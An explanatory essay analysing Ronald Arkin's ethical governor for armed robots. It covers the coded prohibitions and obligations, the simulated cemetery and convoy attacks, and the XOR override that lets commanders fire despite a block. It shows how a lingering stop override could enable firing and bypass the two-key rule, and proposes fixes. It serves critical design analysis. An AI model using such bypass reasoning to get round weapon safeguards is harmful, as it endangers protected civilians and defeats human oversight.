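# Overriding a robot weapon's ethical governor by accepting responsibility on the record

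## The ethical governor and how it blocks an attack

An ethical governor is software that sits between the part of an armed robot that proposes attacks and the hardware that would carry them out. It tests each proposed attack against coded rules and blocks any that fail. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the governor with his students between 2006 and 2009. He named it after James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

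Arkin's design also lets human commanders order the robot to fire despite the block, provided that they have read which rules the attack would break, have explicitly accepted responsibility, and have the agreement of a second authorised person. The software would log and report the event. Arkin calls this a positive override, meaning an override to fire. The governor can block an attack for several quite different reasons, so the significance of an override depends on which of them it sets aside.

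### Origin and components

The United States Army Research Office funded the work. Arkin proposed the project in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. That was far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), his final report to the Army, lists the staffing as a tenth of his own time, half the time of each of three graduate students, and somewhat more than a third of an undergraduate's.

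The researchers spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and the public. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents said an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of general opinion. The researchers spent the second year on design and the third on building and testing a proof of concept.

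Arkin's laboratory, the Mobile Robot Lab, described its goal as "an artificial conscience" on its project page, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*. He wanted one because of how human soldiers behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents. He expects a robot to behave more ethically than people do under the same conditions, though not perfectly.

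Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an architecture with these main parts:

- The ethical governor checks each attack after the rest of the software has proposed it.
- Ethical behavioural control builds the same limits into the behaviours that generate the proposals, so that fewer bad ones reach the governor.
- The ethical adaptor keeps a running score, labelled "guilt", which rises when a strike does more damage than the robot had estimated. As the score climbs, the adaptor switches off weapons, the most destructive first.
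- The responsibility advisor explains the rules to operators and commanders, obtains their acceptance of responsibility and handles overrides.

The group built prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and part of the advisor, and tested them in MissionLab, its own software for specifying and simulating robot missions. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan call the advisor "partially implemented" in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. The working software covered the steps before a mission. Arkin calls the results "very preliminary and subject to major revision". He told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Defense Department ever meant to use them, explaining that researchers in his position hand in their work and hear little back.

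### Law, orders and coded rules

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern how parties may fight once an armed conflict has begun. Attackers must tell combatants from civilians. They may not fire on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and they may not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot authorise an attack that the law forbids. For example, a commander may forbid all fire outside a marked zone, even where the law would allow it.

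Arkin's group coded both as "constraints." A prohibition forbids an attack under stated conditions and may come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. An obligation requires an attack under stated conditions and comes only from the rules of engagement. In the prototype, one obligation requires the robot to engage enemy convoys. A single applicable prohibition blocks an attack, whatever the obligations require. If no prohibition applies, the governor still blocks the attack unless at least one obligation applies.

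The robot needs an obligation to attack as well as legal permission. Arkin and colleagues want people to spell out in advance what the robot is to attack, and they expect this to help in assigning responsibility for the killing. They therefore reject letting a robot fire whenever the rules permit it, though they grant that this is conceivable. If a robot built their way meets an enemy tank that no obligation covers, it will fly on without attacking.

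Each constraint is a short record with fixed fields. The one that matters most in the group's demonstrations protects cultural sites:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Text forbidding attacks on cultural property, including buildings devoted to religion, art or science |
| Active | Yes |
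| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The software uses each rule's type, active flag and logical form, and ignores any rule whose flag is off. Human readers use the descriptions to learn why the governor blocked or allowed an attack. Every rule therefore exists as both a sentence and a formula, and somebody has to make sure that the two agree. Arkin and colleagues assign that work to the party who writes the rules of engagement and the party who translates them into machine-readable form, and hold that both bear great responsibility. They note that badly worded rules of engagement have already contributed to needless deaths and violations among human soldiers.

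### The order of the checks

The algorithm starts with conditions on the mission as a whole. Someone must have authorised the robot to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and someone must have assumed responsibility. Someone must therefore accept responsibility before the robot fires any shot, including those that the governor permits.

One module of the governor turns sensor data, information about the target, the proposed action and the geography of the mission into true-or-false assertions, such as that the target is inside a kill zone (an area in which the mission orders allow attacks) or near a medical facility. It recomputes these assertions every time the robot's controller proposes an action, so a block ends when the facts behind it no longer hold.

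The robot's perception software must first label each candidate target as, for example, combatant or noncombatant, and estimate how certain the label is. If the certainty is below a threshold that planners set before the mission, the target is ineligible, though the robot may manoeuvre to get a better look. Every later step depends on reliable labels, and Arkin and colleagues concede that accurate identification in combat was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They assume that better sensors and faster processing will eventually make it possible.

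The governor next evaluates the logical form of every active prohibition. (In the group's papers, the set of prohibitions counts as "satisfied" when every prohibition in it is false.) If any prohibition is true, the governor sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the controller and the robot's actuators, and the attack does not go out. If the attack is suppressed because an identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise, the robot reports, replans and continues its mission.

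If no prohibition applies, the governor evaluates the obligations, and one true obligation is enough. With none, it suppresses the attack just as it would for a prohibition. What remains is to find a way of attacking that does not cause excessive harm. Condensed into a line, the governor lets an attack through only if

C ∧ ¬(P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ W

where C means that the target's identity is certain enough, each P is an active prohibition, each O is an active obligation, and W means that the search for a weapon and a release position has succeeded. All four terms must be true, and any one of them can produce a block.

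### The search for a weapon and a release position

Proportionality is the hardest of these requirements to put into code, because it means weighing the value of destroying a target against a different kind of thing, the harm to people and buildings nearby. The group handled this with a table. Planners rate the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5, and the rating determines how much collateral damage the governor allows.

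| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The values in the table were hypothetical, chosen so that the demonstrations would run. They are not US policy or any court's reading of the law. The design still requires someone to give each target a number, and at level 5 the table forbids no attack on grounds of collateral damage.

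The search begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software considers the release positions from which that weapon would succeed, discards those that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the position that would cause the least harm. If even that position exceeds the table's limits, or if every position breaks a prohibition, the software repeats the process with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the software returns a failure and the governor blocks the attack.

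Arkin and colleagues base this step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, so long as they are proportionate. Walzer also requires the attacker to try to reduce them. The search only partly meets this requirement, because it stops at the first weapon whose best position is tolerable, even if a smaller weapon might kill fewer bystanders. In the group's invented figures for a convoy of two to four vehicles, a 500-pound guided bomb is 90 per cent effective and has a danger radius for noncombatants of 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile is 20 per cent effective and has a radius of 20 feet.

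In one simulated mission, such a convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a stationary taxi. No prohibition initially bars the attack, and the obligation to engage convoys applies. The search discards positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects it, and positions from which it would damage the apartment block, because the harm would exceed the tolerated level. It settles on a position that spares both buildings but may kill the civilians in the taxi. The governor permits that attack because the expected harm is within the table's limits.

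### The cemetery scenario

The best-known demonstration is based on a real event. In September 2006 the US military acknowledged that it had considered bombing more than 100 Taliban insurgents in southern Afghanistan but decided against it after finding that they were on the grounds of a cemetery, probably at a funeral. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reports that the acknowledgement came after an NBC correspondent published a drone photograph taken that July. NBC put the number of men at 190 and quoted an unnamed officer on the frustration of those who had them in their sights.

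In the simulation, an unmanned aircraft flies a set path through two kill zones, one of which contains a cemetery. Inside the zones, it is authorized to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The group programmed the aircraft's controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. The targets have a military necessity of 2, which allows low collateral damage at most.

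The aircraft finds a gathering of enemy soldiers in the cemetery, and the controller proposes to attack. The governor's assertions include that the target is within the kill zone, is identified, is a muster (a gathering of soldiers), and is close to a cultural landmark. Because the target is identified and close to a landmark, the Cultural Proximity Prohibition is true, and the governor suppresses the attack. The algorithm puts the prohibition first, so the governor doesn't go on to check the obligations or choose a weapon. An obligation to fire did exist. Arkin and colleagues report that, in a demonstration of the advisor on the same scenario, the software showed the user both that the mission obliged an attack on such targets and that a prohibition ruled it out near cultural property.

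When the governor blocks an attack, it sends the rule that caused the block to the robot's planning software, so that the human commander can learn the reason. The simulation was a modest test, because it supplied the facts, the programmers had already decided that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and the outcome followed logically. It shows that the governor can apply a rule to the facts it is given and suppress the shot. It could not test whether a real aircraft could tell a funeral party of fighters from one of villagers.

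The prototype's origin field, which one programmer fills in with a few words, lists the laws of war as the source of the rule against attacking cemeteries. In the real event, the source was unclear. NBC attributed the decision to the rules of engagement, while the military gave no reason in its statement, though it claimed to hold a higher moral standard than the enemy. CBS News adds that defense officials had repeatedly said they could not promise to avoid religious and cultural sites in every battle, since militants often take cover in them. The source matters because an officer with authority over the rules of engagement could have lifted the ban if it was an order, but nobody in the chain of command could have done so if it was law.

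The military's statement limited the decision to "that specific location and time". The governor would have behaved in much the same way. If the men had walked out of the cemetery but stayed inside the kill zone, the governor would have evaluated the next proposal without the assertion about the landmark, and that prohibition would no longer have applied.

### What a block can mean

The governor sends the weapons the same signal not to fire whichever of these reasons applies, but an override to fire means something different for each one.

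- A prohibition from the laws of war applies. If the facts and the coding are right, the attack is illegal and no officer has authority to order it. A person who overrides this block sets the law aside.
- A prohibition from the rules of engagement applies, for instance because the enemy is outside the mission's boundaries. The attack may be perfectly lawful. The override breaks an order, which the officers who issued it could have changed.
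- No obligation applies. Nobody has forbidden the attack, but nobody has ordered it either, and the override supplies an order that the planners left out.
- The target is uncertain. Here the person overriding puts a human identification in place of the machine's. If it is mistaken, the dead may be civilians.
- The expected collateral damage is excessive. The person may be accepting harm that the law would call disproportionate, or may only think that the planners rated the target too low. Under the prototype's table, moving a target from level 2 to level 3 makes medium damage permissible with no override at all.

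The adaptor can also disarm the robot once its guilt score passes the maximum. The score reflects damage from earlier attacks, not the current one. Arkin and colleagues suggest that operators might be able to override the disarming too if they explicitly take responsibility.

Any of the five blocks may also be a mistake. Arkin and colleagues allow for deficiencies in the coded rules and in how the operator or the software applies them, though their concern is with a robot that attacks when it should not. The same faults can stop an attack that ought to go ahead. Suppose the robot's map shows a cemetery where there is only a walled field. The governor then reasons correctly from a false assertion, and a commander who knows the ground and overrides the block violates nothing. (A cemetery missing from the map is the more dangerous error, since no assertion appears and no block follows.)

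A fault in the coding is harder to spot. The written cultural rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form blocks an attack on any identified target near a landmark, whether or not the landmark would be damaged. The block comes before the software has considered a weapon, so the formula treats the prototype's chain gun, which has a structural damage radius of half a foot, the same as the 500-pound bomb. In the convoy mission, the group handled the hospital differently, ruling out only the release positions from which the bomb would damage it. The difference hardly matters for men standing among the graves, but if they were on a road beside the cemetery wall, the formula would forbid an attack that the written rule may allow.

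An operator who sees the message "Cultural Proximity Prohibition" cannot tell from it whether the map is right or the formula is too broad. To find out, the operator would have to know the ground or the code. The override simply reverses the governor's setting, so the operator can use it without knowing either.

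## How an override restores permission to fire

A single true-or-false variable, which Arkin and colleagues call permission to fire, determines whether the robot can use its weapons. The governor normally sets this variable, and an override reverses whatever value the governor has set. The same override can therefore let the robot fire despite a block or stop an attack that the governor would allow.

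### The truth table

The design combines the governor's setting with the operator's override by exclusive OR (XOR), a logical operation whose result is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

final permission = governor's setting XOR operator's override

Two inputs give four cases.

| Case | Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final permission | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False (do not fire) | False (no override) | False (cannot fire) | The block stands |
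| 2 | False (do not fire) | True (override) | True (can fire) | The operator commands the robot to fire despite the block |
| 3 | True (permission to fire) | False (no override) | True (can fire) | The robot is obliged to fire |
| 4 | True (permission to fire) | True (override) | False (cannot fire) | The operator cancels the permission |

Case 2 is the override to fire and case 4 is the override to stop.

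### Why stopping takes one person and firing takes two

The table is symmetrical, but the procedure is stricter for permitting an attack than for stopping one. A single operator can stop an attack from the console, for any reason and without first reading an explanation. Arkin and colleagues compare this to an emergency stop, and Arkin described it to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button". An override to fire needs coded authorisation from two people, who must first go through the rules that the attack would break.

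The difference makes sense because wrongly stopping an attack usually loses a target, which the robot or another unit may find again, while wrongly overriding a block may kill people whom the law protects. Arkin and his co-authors warn that overrides that permit firing could lead to atrocities. A stop must also come before the missile leaves the aircraft, and finding a second person would often take too long.

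Stopping the robot can still lead to deaths. The group acknowledges that an autonomous robot might defend soldiers under attack, and an operator who stopped it by mistake would leave them exposed. The design allows for this risk. The operator is supposed to see which mission obligations the stop neglects, but the system sets permission to fire to false at once, whether or not anyone has read them.

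### The two-key rule

The requirement for two people comes from precept DSP-15 in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which calls for at least two independent messages before an unmanned system fires a weapon but does not require two people. Each message must result from a separate action, and the system must receive them in the proper order and validate both. One message arms the weapon and the other fires it. A robot that has received only the arming command may not fire, even if it has already selected a target.

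DSP-15 is meant to keep a single fault from firing a weapon. The messages it requires come from the "authorized entity(ies)", which can be individual operators or control elements, and control elements may be machines. One soldier working two switches would satisfy the precept. Some highly automated arrangements apparently would too, since its examples include a naval weapons system with a mode that, once someone has enabled it, selects and engages air targets without further human input.

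Arkin and colleagues adapted the precept for overrides. Under their version, an override to fire takes effect only if:

- the system receives at least two independent, unique and validated messages in the proper sequence;
- the messages come from two different authorised command entities, each acting separately;
- neither message originates on the robot's launching platform.

The last condition is stricter in Arkin's version than in the 2007 guide, because the robot can supply neither key. The guide's wording is that "both messages should not originate" on the launching platform, which leaves room for one of them to do so. In one of its examples, a satellite-navigation check on the aircraft controls arming, and the command to fire comes from elsewhere. In Arkin's version, the two key-holders would ideally be the operator and the operator's immediate superior, and the responsibility advisor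 would validate their messages.

DSP-15 makes it likely that somebody meant to fire. With these changes, the two-key rule is supposed to ensure that two people have separately decided to override the governor's block. But the second person can go along with the first even when their two messages come from separate actions and are therefore independent in the engineering sense.

Order matters in DSP-15 because arming a weapon and firing it are different steps. In their adaptation, Arkin's group kept the phrase about proper sequence but did not specify what the two override messages contain, who sends the first, or how much time may pass between them. If the operator goes first, the superior is approving a request, but if the superior goes first, the operator may be carrying out an order.

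The original rule has since become weaker. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists the two-message requirement as one of many considerations under a precept on unintended firing, and uses "should" instead of the earlier precept's "shall". The number DSP-15 now belongs to a precept on common user controls. Both messages may come from one controller, which may be a person or software, but another precept requires the controller to get permission from the command authority before firing.

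### What happens if an override stays set

XOR gives the intended answer for a single decision. But the governor makes a new decision every time the robot's controller proposes an attack, and Arkin and colleagues do not say whether an override resets between decisions. If it stays set, the robot can fire when the governor blocks an attack but not when it permits one. They do not discuss this problem, but it follows from applying their table repeatedly.

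Suppose the robot finds an enemy convoy on an empty road.

1. The governor sets permission to true. Nobody has overridden it, so the robot can fire.
2. The operator sees something odd about the vehicles and stops the attack. True XOR true is false, and the robot cannot fire.
3. A bus full of civilians pulls up beside the convoy. Every available weapon would now cause more harm than the target's rating allows, so the governor switches to "do not fire". The operator's override is still set. False XOR true is true, and the robot can fire.

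The operator has ordered a stop and the governor has blocked the attack, but the arrival of civilians has enabled the weapons, even though the operator has not touched the controls since step 2.

The reversal also bypasses the two-key rule. Case 2 of the table is supposed to require two people, but the robot has reached it through a stop that required only one. An operator could do this on purpose. In the cemetery scenario, one person could press stop while the fighters were still on the road and the governor would have permitted an attack, then wait for them to walk in among the graves. An implementation could require two keys for case 2 however the robot reached it, but Arkin's group requires them for the act of overriding, which in this example is already over.

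Another of their safeguards might catch the error, but only if a person has to pull the trigger. They advise that when someone fires in breach of a rule, the robot should first show a warning and then require another trigger pull. In case 3, the robot fires without any trigger pull. Cases 2 and 3 also set the same variable to the same value, so unless the software records which case set it, the rest of the robot cannot distinguish an attack the governor has approved from one it has blocked.

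If an override to fire stays set, it causes the opposite problem. Two officers authorise an attack on the men in the cemetery, and the men then walk out into the open part of the kill zone. The attack no longer breaks the rule the officers set aside, so the governor permits it, and XOR with the override then forbids it. This failure is the safer of the two, but it would baffle people in the field.

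A generous reading is that Arkin's group meant a momentary override that flips the variable once and then lapses. This removes the reversal, but the override would no longer work as an emergency stop. At the next proposal, the governor would evaluate the same convoy on the same empty road and set permission back to true, so the operator would have to keep pressing the button.

Clearing the override whenever the governor changes its setting works a little better. When the bus arrives, the governor blocks the attack, the software clears the override, and the robot holds its fire. But when the bus drives away, the governor permits the attack again, and with no stop in force, the robot fires on a convoy that the operator had ruled out, perhaps for a reason unrelated to the bus.

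Weapons engineers already knew that a command could remain in effect after the situation it was meant for had changed. The Department of Defense guide of 2007 describes an unmanned aircraft that loses its radio link just after receiving a command to fire, turns for home as programmed, and then regains the link. The guide does not say whether the aircraft would then carry out the old command, but it recommends designing the aircraft to return to an expected state. It also recommends considering a "time of validity" for every safety-critical command, including the arming and firing commands under DSP-15. Arkin's group adopted the two messages from DSP-15 but not the advice about time.

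### A repair with separate inputs

The trouble comes from using one input for two opposite commands. The Department of Defense guide of 2007 recommends that the switch which finally initiates a weapon should have only one function, and the same principle would be sensible here. A simple repair gives each command its own input:

final permission = (governor OR two-key authorisation) AND NOT stop

The robot can fire if the governor permits the attack or if two authorised people have overridden the block, provided that nobody has pressed stop. In the four cases of the original table, the formula gives the same results as XOR. It differs when the governor changes its setting while an override is in force, as in the convoy example:

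| Moment | Governor's setting | Final permission with XOR | Final permission with separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The convoy is alone on the road | True | True | True |
| The operator presses stop | True | False | False |
| The bus arrives | False | **True** | False |
| The bus leaves | True | False | False |

With separate inputs, a stop holds until the operator releases it, whatever the governor's output. The formula also works in the cemetery case, where the officers' authorisation lets the robot fire while the governor is blocking the attack. When the men leave the graves and the governor permits the attack, the formula still evaluates to true.

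A stop also takes priority over an override to fire if both are in force. The 2007 guide notes that designers may need to specify a hierarchy among conflicting commands. Ranking the stop first fits the guide's separate requirement for an abort function that returns the system to a safe state. XOR cannot express such a hierarchy because it cannot represent both commands at once. Arkin's image of a red button for stopping suggests a separate control, so the repair may be closer to what he intended than the published formula.

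The repair also creates a hazard. While a two-key authorisation is in force, the bracket is true whatever the governor finds, so only a stop can prevent an attack. If the two officers authorise an attack on one group of fighters and the authorisation stays in force, the governor would have no effect on any target for the rest of the mission, and the robot could also fire on the next group, even one beside a hospital. XOR has a similar fault, since it would enable the attack near the hospital while forbidding the lawful ones.

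An authorisation to fire has to name a target and expire. The Department of Defense guide of 2021 recommends considering a time of validity for safety-significant commands. It also recommends that a system reject any command that is not valid for its current state and notify the operator. For an override, this would mean that the authorisation lapses when the target is destroyed, when the robot loses track of it, or when a set time runs out. A stop should also cancel any authorisation still in force. Otherwise, an operator who released the stop expecting to hand control back to the governor would revive an old order to fire.

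### Which rules still bind after an override

An authorisation may be limited to one target for one minute, but Arkin and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how much of the governor it switches off. In their description of the procedure, the operator sees each rule that the attack would violate and checks off each one separately, and "one or more constraints may be removed". They also intended each rule's active flag to show whether an operator had overridden it. This implies that the rules nobody has lifted stay in force. In their truth table, however, an override changes the governor's final answer from false to true, which bypasses every rule at once.

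In the cemetery scenario, the Cultural Proximity Prohibition has blocked the attack, and two authorised people decide to go ahead with it.

If the two people lift only the rule protecting the cemetery, the governor runs its checks again without it. An obligation to attack groups of soldiers applies, so the software then looks for a weapon and a release position. If it estimates that the attack would kill too many villagers for a target of such low military necessity, the governor blocks the attack again. It would also block the attack if the fighters surrendered or left the kill zone, because other prohibitions cover those situations.

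Under the truth table, none of those later checks can prevent the attack. Arkin's group would have the robot keep monitoring for violations after an override, but only warn the operator about them. If the fighters raised their hands, the operator would see a message about surrender and could still fire. This version fits the group's description of a "system bypass" and its claim that an override turns an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier, under a human's direct authority.

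The procedure and the truth table would give the same result if the software required operators to lift every violated rule before accepting an override, and if nothing changed before the shot. But operators may lift one rule and leave another in place. If the cemetery had a clinic beside it, two prohibitions might apply. If an operator lifted only the cultural one, the procedure would still block the shot, whereas the truth table would permit it.

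The choice of weapon is also unclear, because the governor blocked the attack before searching for a weapon, so no weapon or release position has been approved when the operator overrides it. If the override lifts only the single rule, the software goes on to that search, which applies limits on harm. A total bypass skips the search, so either the operator chooses the weapon, which would suit a robot acting as an extension of the soldier, or the robot carries out whatever attack its controller first proposed. Arkin's group does not say which. The difference could be large, since the simulated aircraft carried 500-pound bombs as well as the far less destructive Hellfire missiles. Under the Department of Defense guide of 2007, the robot would at least have to identify the weapon to the operator before releasing it.

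Rule-by-rule lifting looks safer, but it works only when a prohibition is what prevents the robot from firing. If the robot is unsure what the target is, the obstacle is a threshold rather than a rule that can be checked off. If the expected harm is too great, the obstacle is the proportionality table. If no obligation to fire applies, removing prohibitions has no effect. Arkin and colleagues evidently expected overrides in that last situation, since they want the robot to warn an operator who is about to fire without an obligation to do so.

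A more precise design would let the two key-holders change one named item for one target. They might lift a prohibition, confirm an identification, add an obligation or raise the limit on collateral damage. The governor would then run again with that change, and everything else would still bind, including the search for the least harmful release position. With the stop kept separate, the formula becomes

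final permission = (governor's result after the authorised change) AND NOT stop

This takes longer than a total bypass. Commanders convinced that an attack was necessary might have to make several changes before the governor permitted it, and in an emergency they could run out of time. But each authorisation would identify the judgement that the two people had substituted for the software's, whereas a bare override shows only that they wanted to fire.

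An override meant to stop an attack has to cancel permission to fire outright. Arkin's group allows an operator to remove "one or all" of the obligations behind an attack, but the governor needs only one, so an operator who removed one and overlooked another would not stop the attack.

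## What the operator must read, confirm and sign

Arkin and colleagues designed two procedures for accepting responsibility, and the responsibility advisor runs both. Before a mission, the operator accepts responsibility for sending the robot out. During a mission, an operator who wants to fire on a target the governor has blocked goes through a separate procedure for that attack. In each case, the operator reads explanations on a screen, ticks or clicks to acknowledge them, and then confirms.

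### Accepting a mission

The pre-mission procedure focuses on obligations because the robot is not allowed to attack without one. Arkin and colleagues require the operator to inspect each obligation, understand why it is there, and acknowledge it. The accompanying text should explain how planners established military necessity, how the robot will identify targets, and how it will work out a proportionate response.

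Operators learn the standing prohibitions in training. Before a mission they see only those that have changed since then, and the design requires them to accept the changes in writing.

The group's prototype has five steps:

1. The user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of his or her latest training. A server checks whether the user has authority to run the mission. (It stood in for the Global Information Grid, the US military's information network.)
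2. The user chooses a mission from a library. He or she can compare missions, read their histories and rehearse them in simulation.
3. The software displays the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain text. The user clicks a box to declare familiarity with each.
4. The software displays any prohibitions that are new or different since the user's training, and the user accepts them in the same way.
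5. The user types his or her name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission. The advisor passes the rules to the governor, and the mission can begin.

The person who types that name accepts responsibility for kinds of attack rather than individual attacks. Arkin and colleagues contrast their approach with one in which planners find a target beforehand and the aircraft receives clearance to fire when it arrives. In their approach, the operator approves classes of target beforehand and the robot decides during the flight whether to fire. In the cemetery scenario, the operator would have accepted an obligation to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside the zone, without knowing that one group would be at a funeral.

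The operator might also have typed the name without seeing the rule that protects cemeteries. Under the five steps, that rule appears only if it has changed since the operator's training. (In a caption in the same paper, the operator confirms every prohibition, so the published account is inconsistent.) Relying on training reduces the number of screens, but training may not be enough. Arkin's slides for a defence-industry audience, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014), cite the Surgeon General's survey of US troops in Iraq, in which 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite their ethics training.

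After the user declares familiarity with an obligation, the prototype's next screen offers case studies from the news, each with a summary, the laws that apply and a relevance rating. This order is odd, because Arkin and colleagues included the case studies to help operators understand their obligations, and by then the operator has already claimed to understand the obligation. The full design would also retrieve similar past missions along with ethicists' verdicts on them, and the operator would have to acknowledge having read and considered those verdicts before the final authorisation.

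Neither version tests understanding. The server can confirm that a user attended a course, and the click shows that the user reached a certain screen. A short question, such as whether the robot may attack a convoy parked outside a clinic, would show more about what the user understands, and the software could check the answer against its own rules.

The commander has an even smaller part. The group wanted the advisor to inform commanders as well as operators, but in the prototype a superior has supposedly screened every mission in the library before the operator logs on. None of the five steps includes a screen where that superior accepts anything.

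### Accepting an override

The override procedure concerns prohibitions, the rules to which the pre-mission screens give the least attention. An operator in the middle of an engagement may therefore be reading the text of a prohibition for the first time since training. Arkin and colleagues describe the parts of the procedure in separate passages and don't say exactly how they fit together, but the natural order is this:

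1. The screen lists each prohibition that the attack would violate, with an explanation of why the software has found a violation and any expert opinion on similar cases. In the cemetery scenario, it would show the Cultural Proximity Prohibition.
2. The operator can ask for more detail, down to a restatement of the relevant laws of war.
3. The operator acknowledges understanding each violation and ticks it off.
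4. The operator and a superior send their authorisations under the two-key rule.
5. When the operator pulls the trigger, a short warning lists any remaining violations and, where it applies, the lack of any obligation to fire. A further pull fires the weapon and confirms responsibility once again.

The group calls the last step a "two-trigger" pull and recommends it but does not strictly require it. Its advantage over the earlier screens is that the warning reflects the situation at the moment of firing. If the robot has recognised that the fighters surrendered after the operator ticked the boxes, the warning can include this.

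The ticks are harder to interpret. If the robot's map wrongly shows a cemetery, an operator who knows the ground has no violation to acknowledge, but must still tick the box to override the block. An operator who knows that the men are standing among graves and wants to attack anyway ticks the same box. Afterwards, nobody could tell from the tick whether the operator was correcting an error of fact or setting the law aside.

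Requiring the operator to give a reason would distinguish the two cases. In Arkin and colleagues' design, the software explains why it blocked the attack, but they don't describe a field for the operator to explain why the attack should go ahead. They also describe the operator's screens but not what the superior sees. A superior who receives only a request for a code would have to rely on the operator's account of the block.

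The operator may have little time to read, confirm and sign. The group would allow overrides to fire only in what Walzer calls an "imminent catastrophe". The detailed explanations are optional, and an operator who believes a catastrophe is minutes away is unlikely to open them.

### What the group built and tested

In 2009 the override interface was still a concept, although Arkin told the Army in his final report that the group had "prototyped and demonstrated" the advisor. His list of demonstration videos includes one of an operator interface for the governor, and its file name contains the abbreviation for permission to fire. The 2014 slides list a six-minute video called "Operator Overrides". The group therefore probably demonstrated some form of override, but it's unclear from the title and running time whether the video showed working software or how much of the acceptance procedure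 it included.

Later publications do not report a finished version. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin and colleagues describe tests of the governor and the adaptor but refer readers to earlier work for the advisor. An override screen would have to remind soldiers of the consequences of their actions in real time, and in 2014 Arkin still listed systems that do this among the open research questions.

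The group ran what it called a feasibility experiment on the pre-mission screens. One of the experimenters played a naive user who logs on and tries to run a mission. The group used two missions to test whether the software displayed all the right obligations and prohibitions.

One was the cemetery scenario, and the other came from "Apache Rules the Night", a video of an American helicopter crew firing on three men who were planting a roadside bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. Arkin and colleagues list several possible violations of the laws of war, including the killing of prisoners. For a similar mission by an unmanned aircraft, their software displayed the operator's duties towards prisoners of war.

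The software passed in both scenarios, so it could retrieve the rules its programmers had stored for each mission. The tests don't show whether the rules would have made any difference, because nobody measured a decision and the experimenter playing a naive user already knew what the screens were for. In the helicopter case, ignorance of the law was probably not the problem. A reminder before take-off might have influenced the pilot, but someone else gave the order to shoot, during the attack.

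Arkin and colleagues knew that this question was open. Their paper mentions "ongoing experiments" on whether people who used the advisor would follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement more closely than people who did not. No published result seems to exist. In his final report, written in September 2009, Arkin declared all the project's goals complete but listed no such study. None of the ten publications on the project page has a title that suggests one, and neither does any publication in Georgia Tech's *Ronald Craig Arkin*, a list of his work that runs to April 2026. These lists may omit a technical report. The laboratory already knew how to run experiments with users, since it had published usability evaluations of robot-mission software in 2004 and 2006.

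*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a score for how ready a weapon is, legally and ethically, for a particular use. Zero means the use would be illegal, one means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. Letters can mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as taking extra care to spare civilians. Part of the evidence would come from simulations of many variants of a mission, and one worked example is the old scenario of the convoy between the hospital, the apartment block and the taxi. Commanders and operators would use the score to decide whether to deploy the weapon. The score is quicker to read than a series of obligations, but the paper does not test what they would do with it.

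An experiment on overrides would need to identify which blocks were mistaken and count overrides of those separately from overrides of correct blocks. Suppose the governor blocks 100 attacks, 90 correctly and 10 by mistake. Operators who override 10 blocks may have found exactly the 10 mistakes, or they may have authorised 10 unlawful attacks, and the override rate would be the same. The experimenters would also need to compare the full procedure with a plain button to tell whether the reading and ticking had any effect.

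### Evidence from drug alerts and browser warnings

Hospitals have used a similar override procedure for years. When a doctor orders a drug that may harm the patient, the prescribing software displays an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 such alerts. Prescribers overrode 52.6 per cent of them, and reviewers who checked a sample judged about 53 per cent of the overrides appropriate. That share ranged from 12 per cent for alerts about kidney function to 92 per cent for alerts about allergies, so most overrides of allergy alerts were sensible responses to a poor warning. A governor's prohibitions could vary just as much, with one formula too broad and another sound, and a single procedure for overriding them all would conceal the difference.

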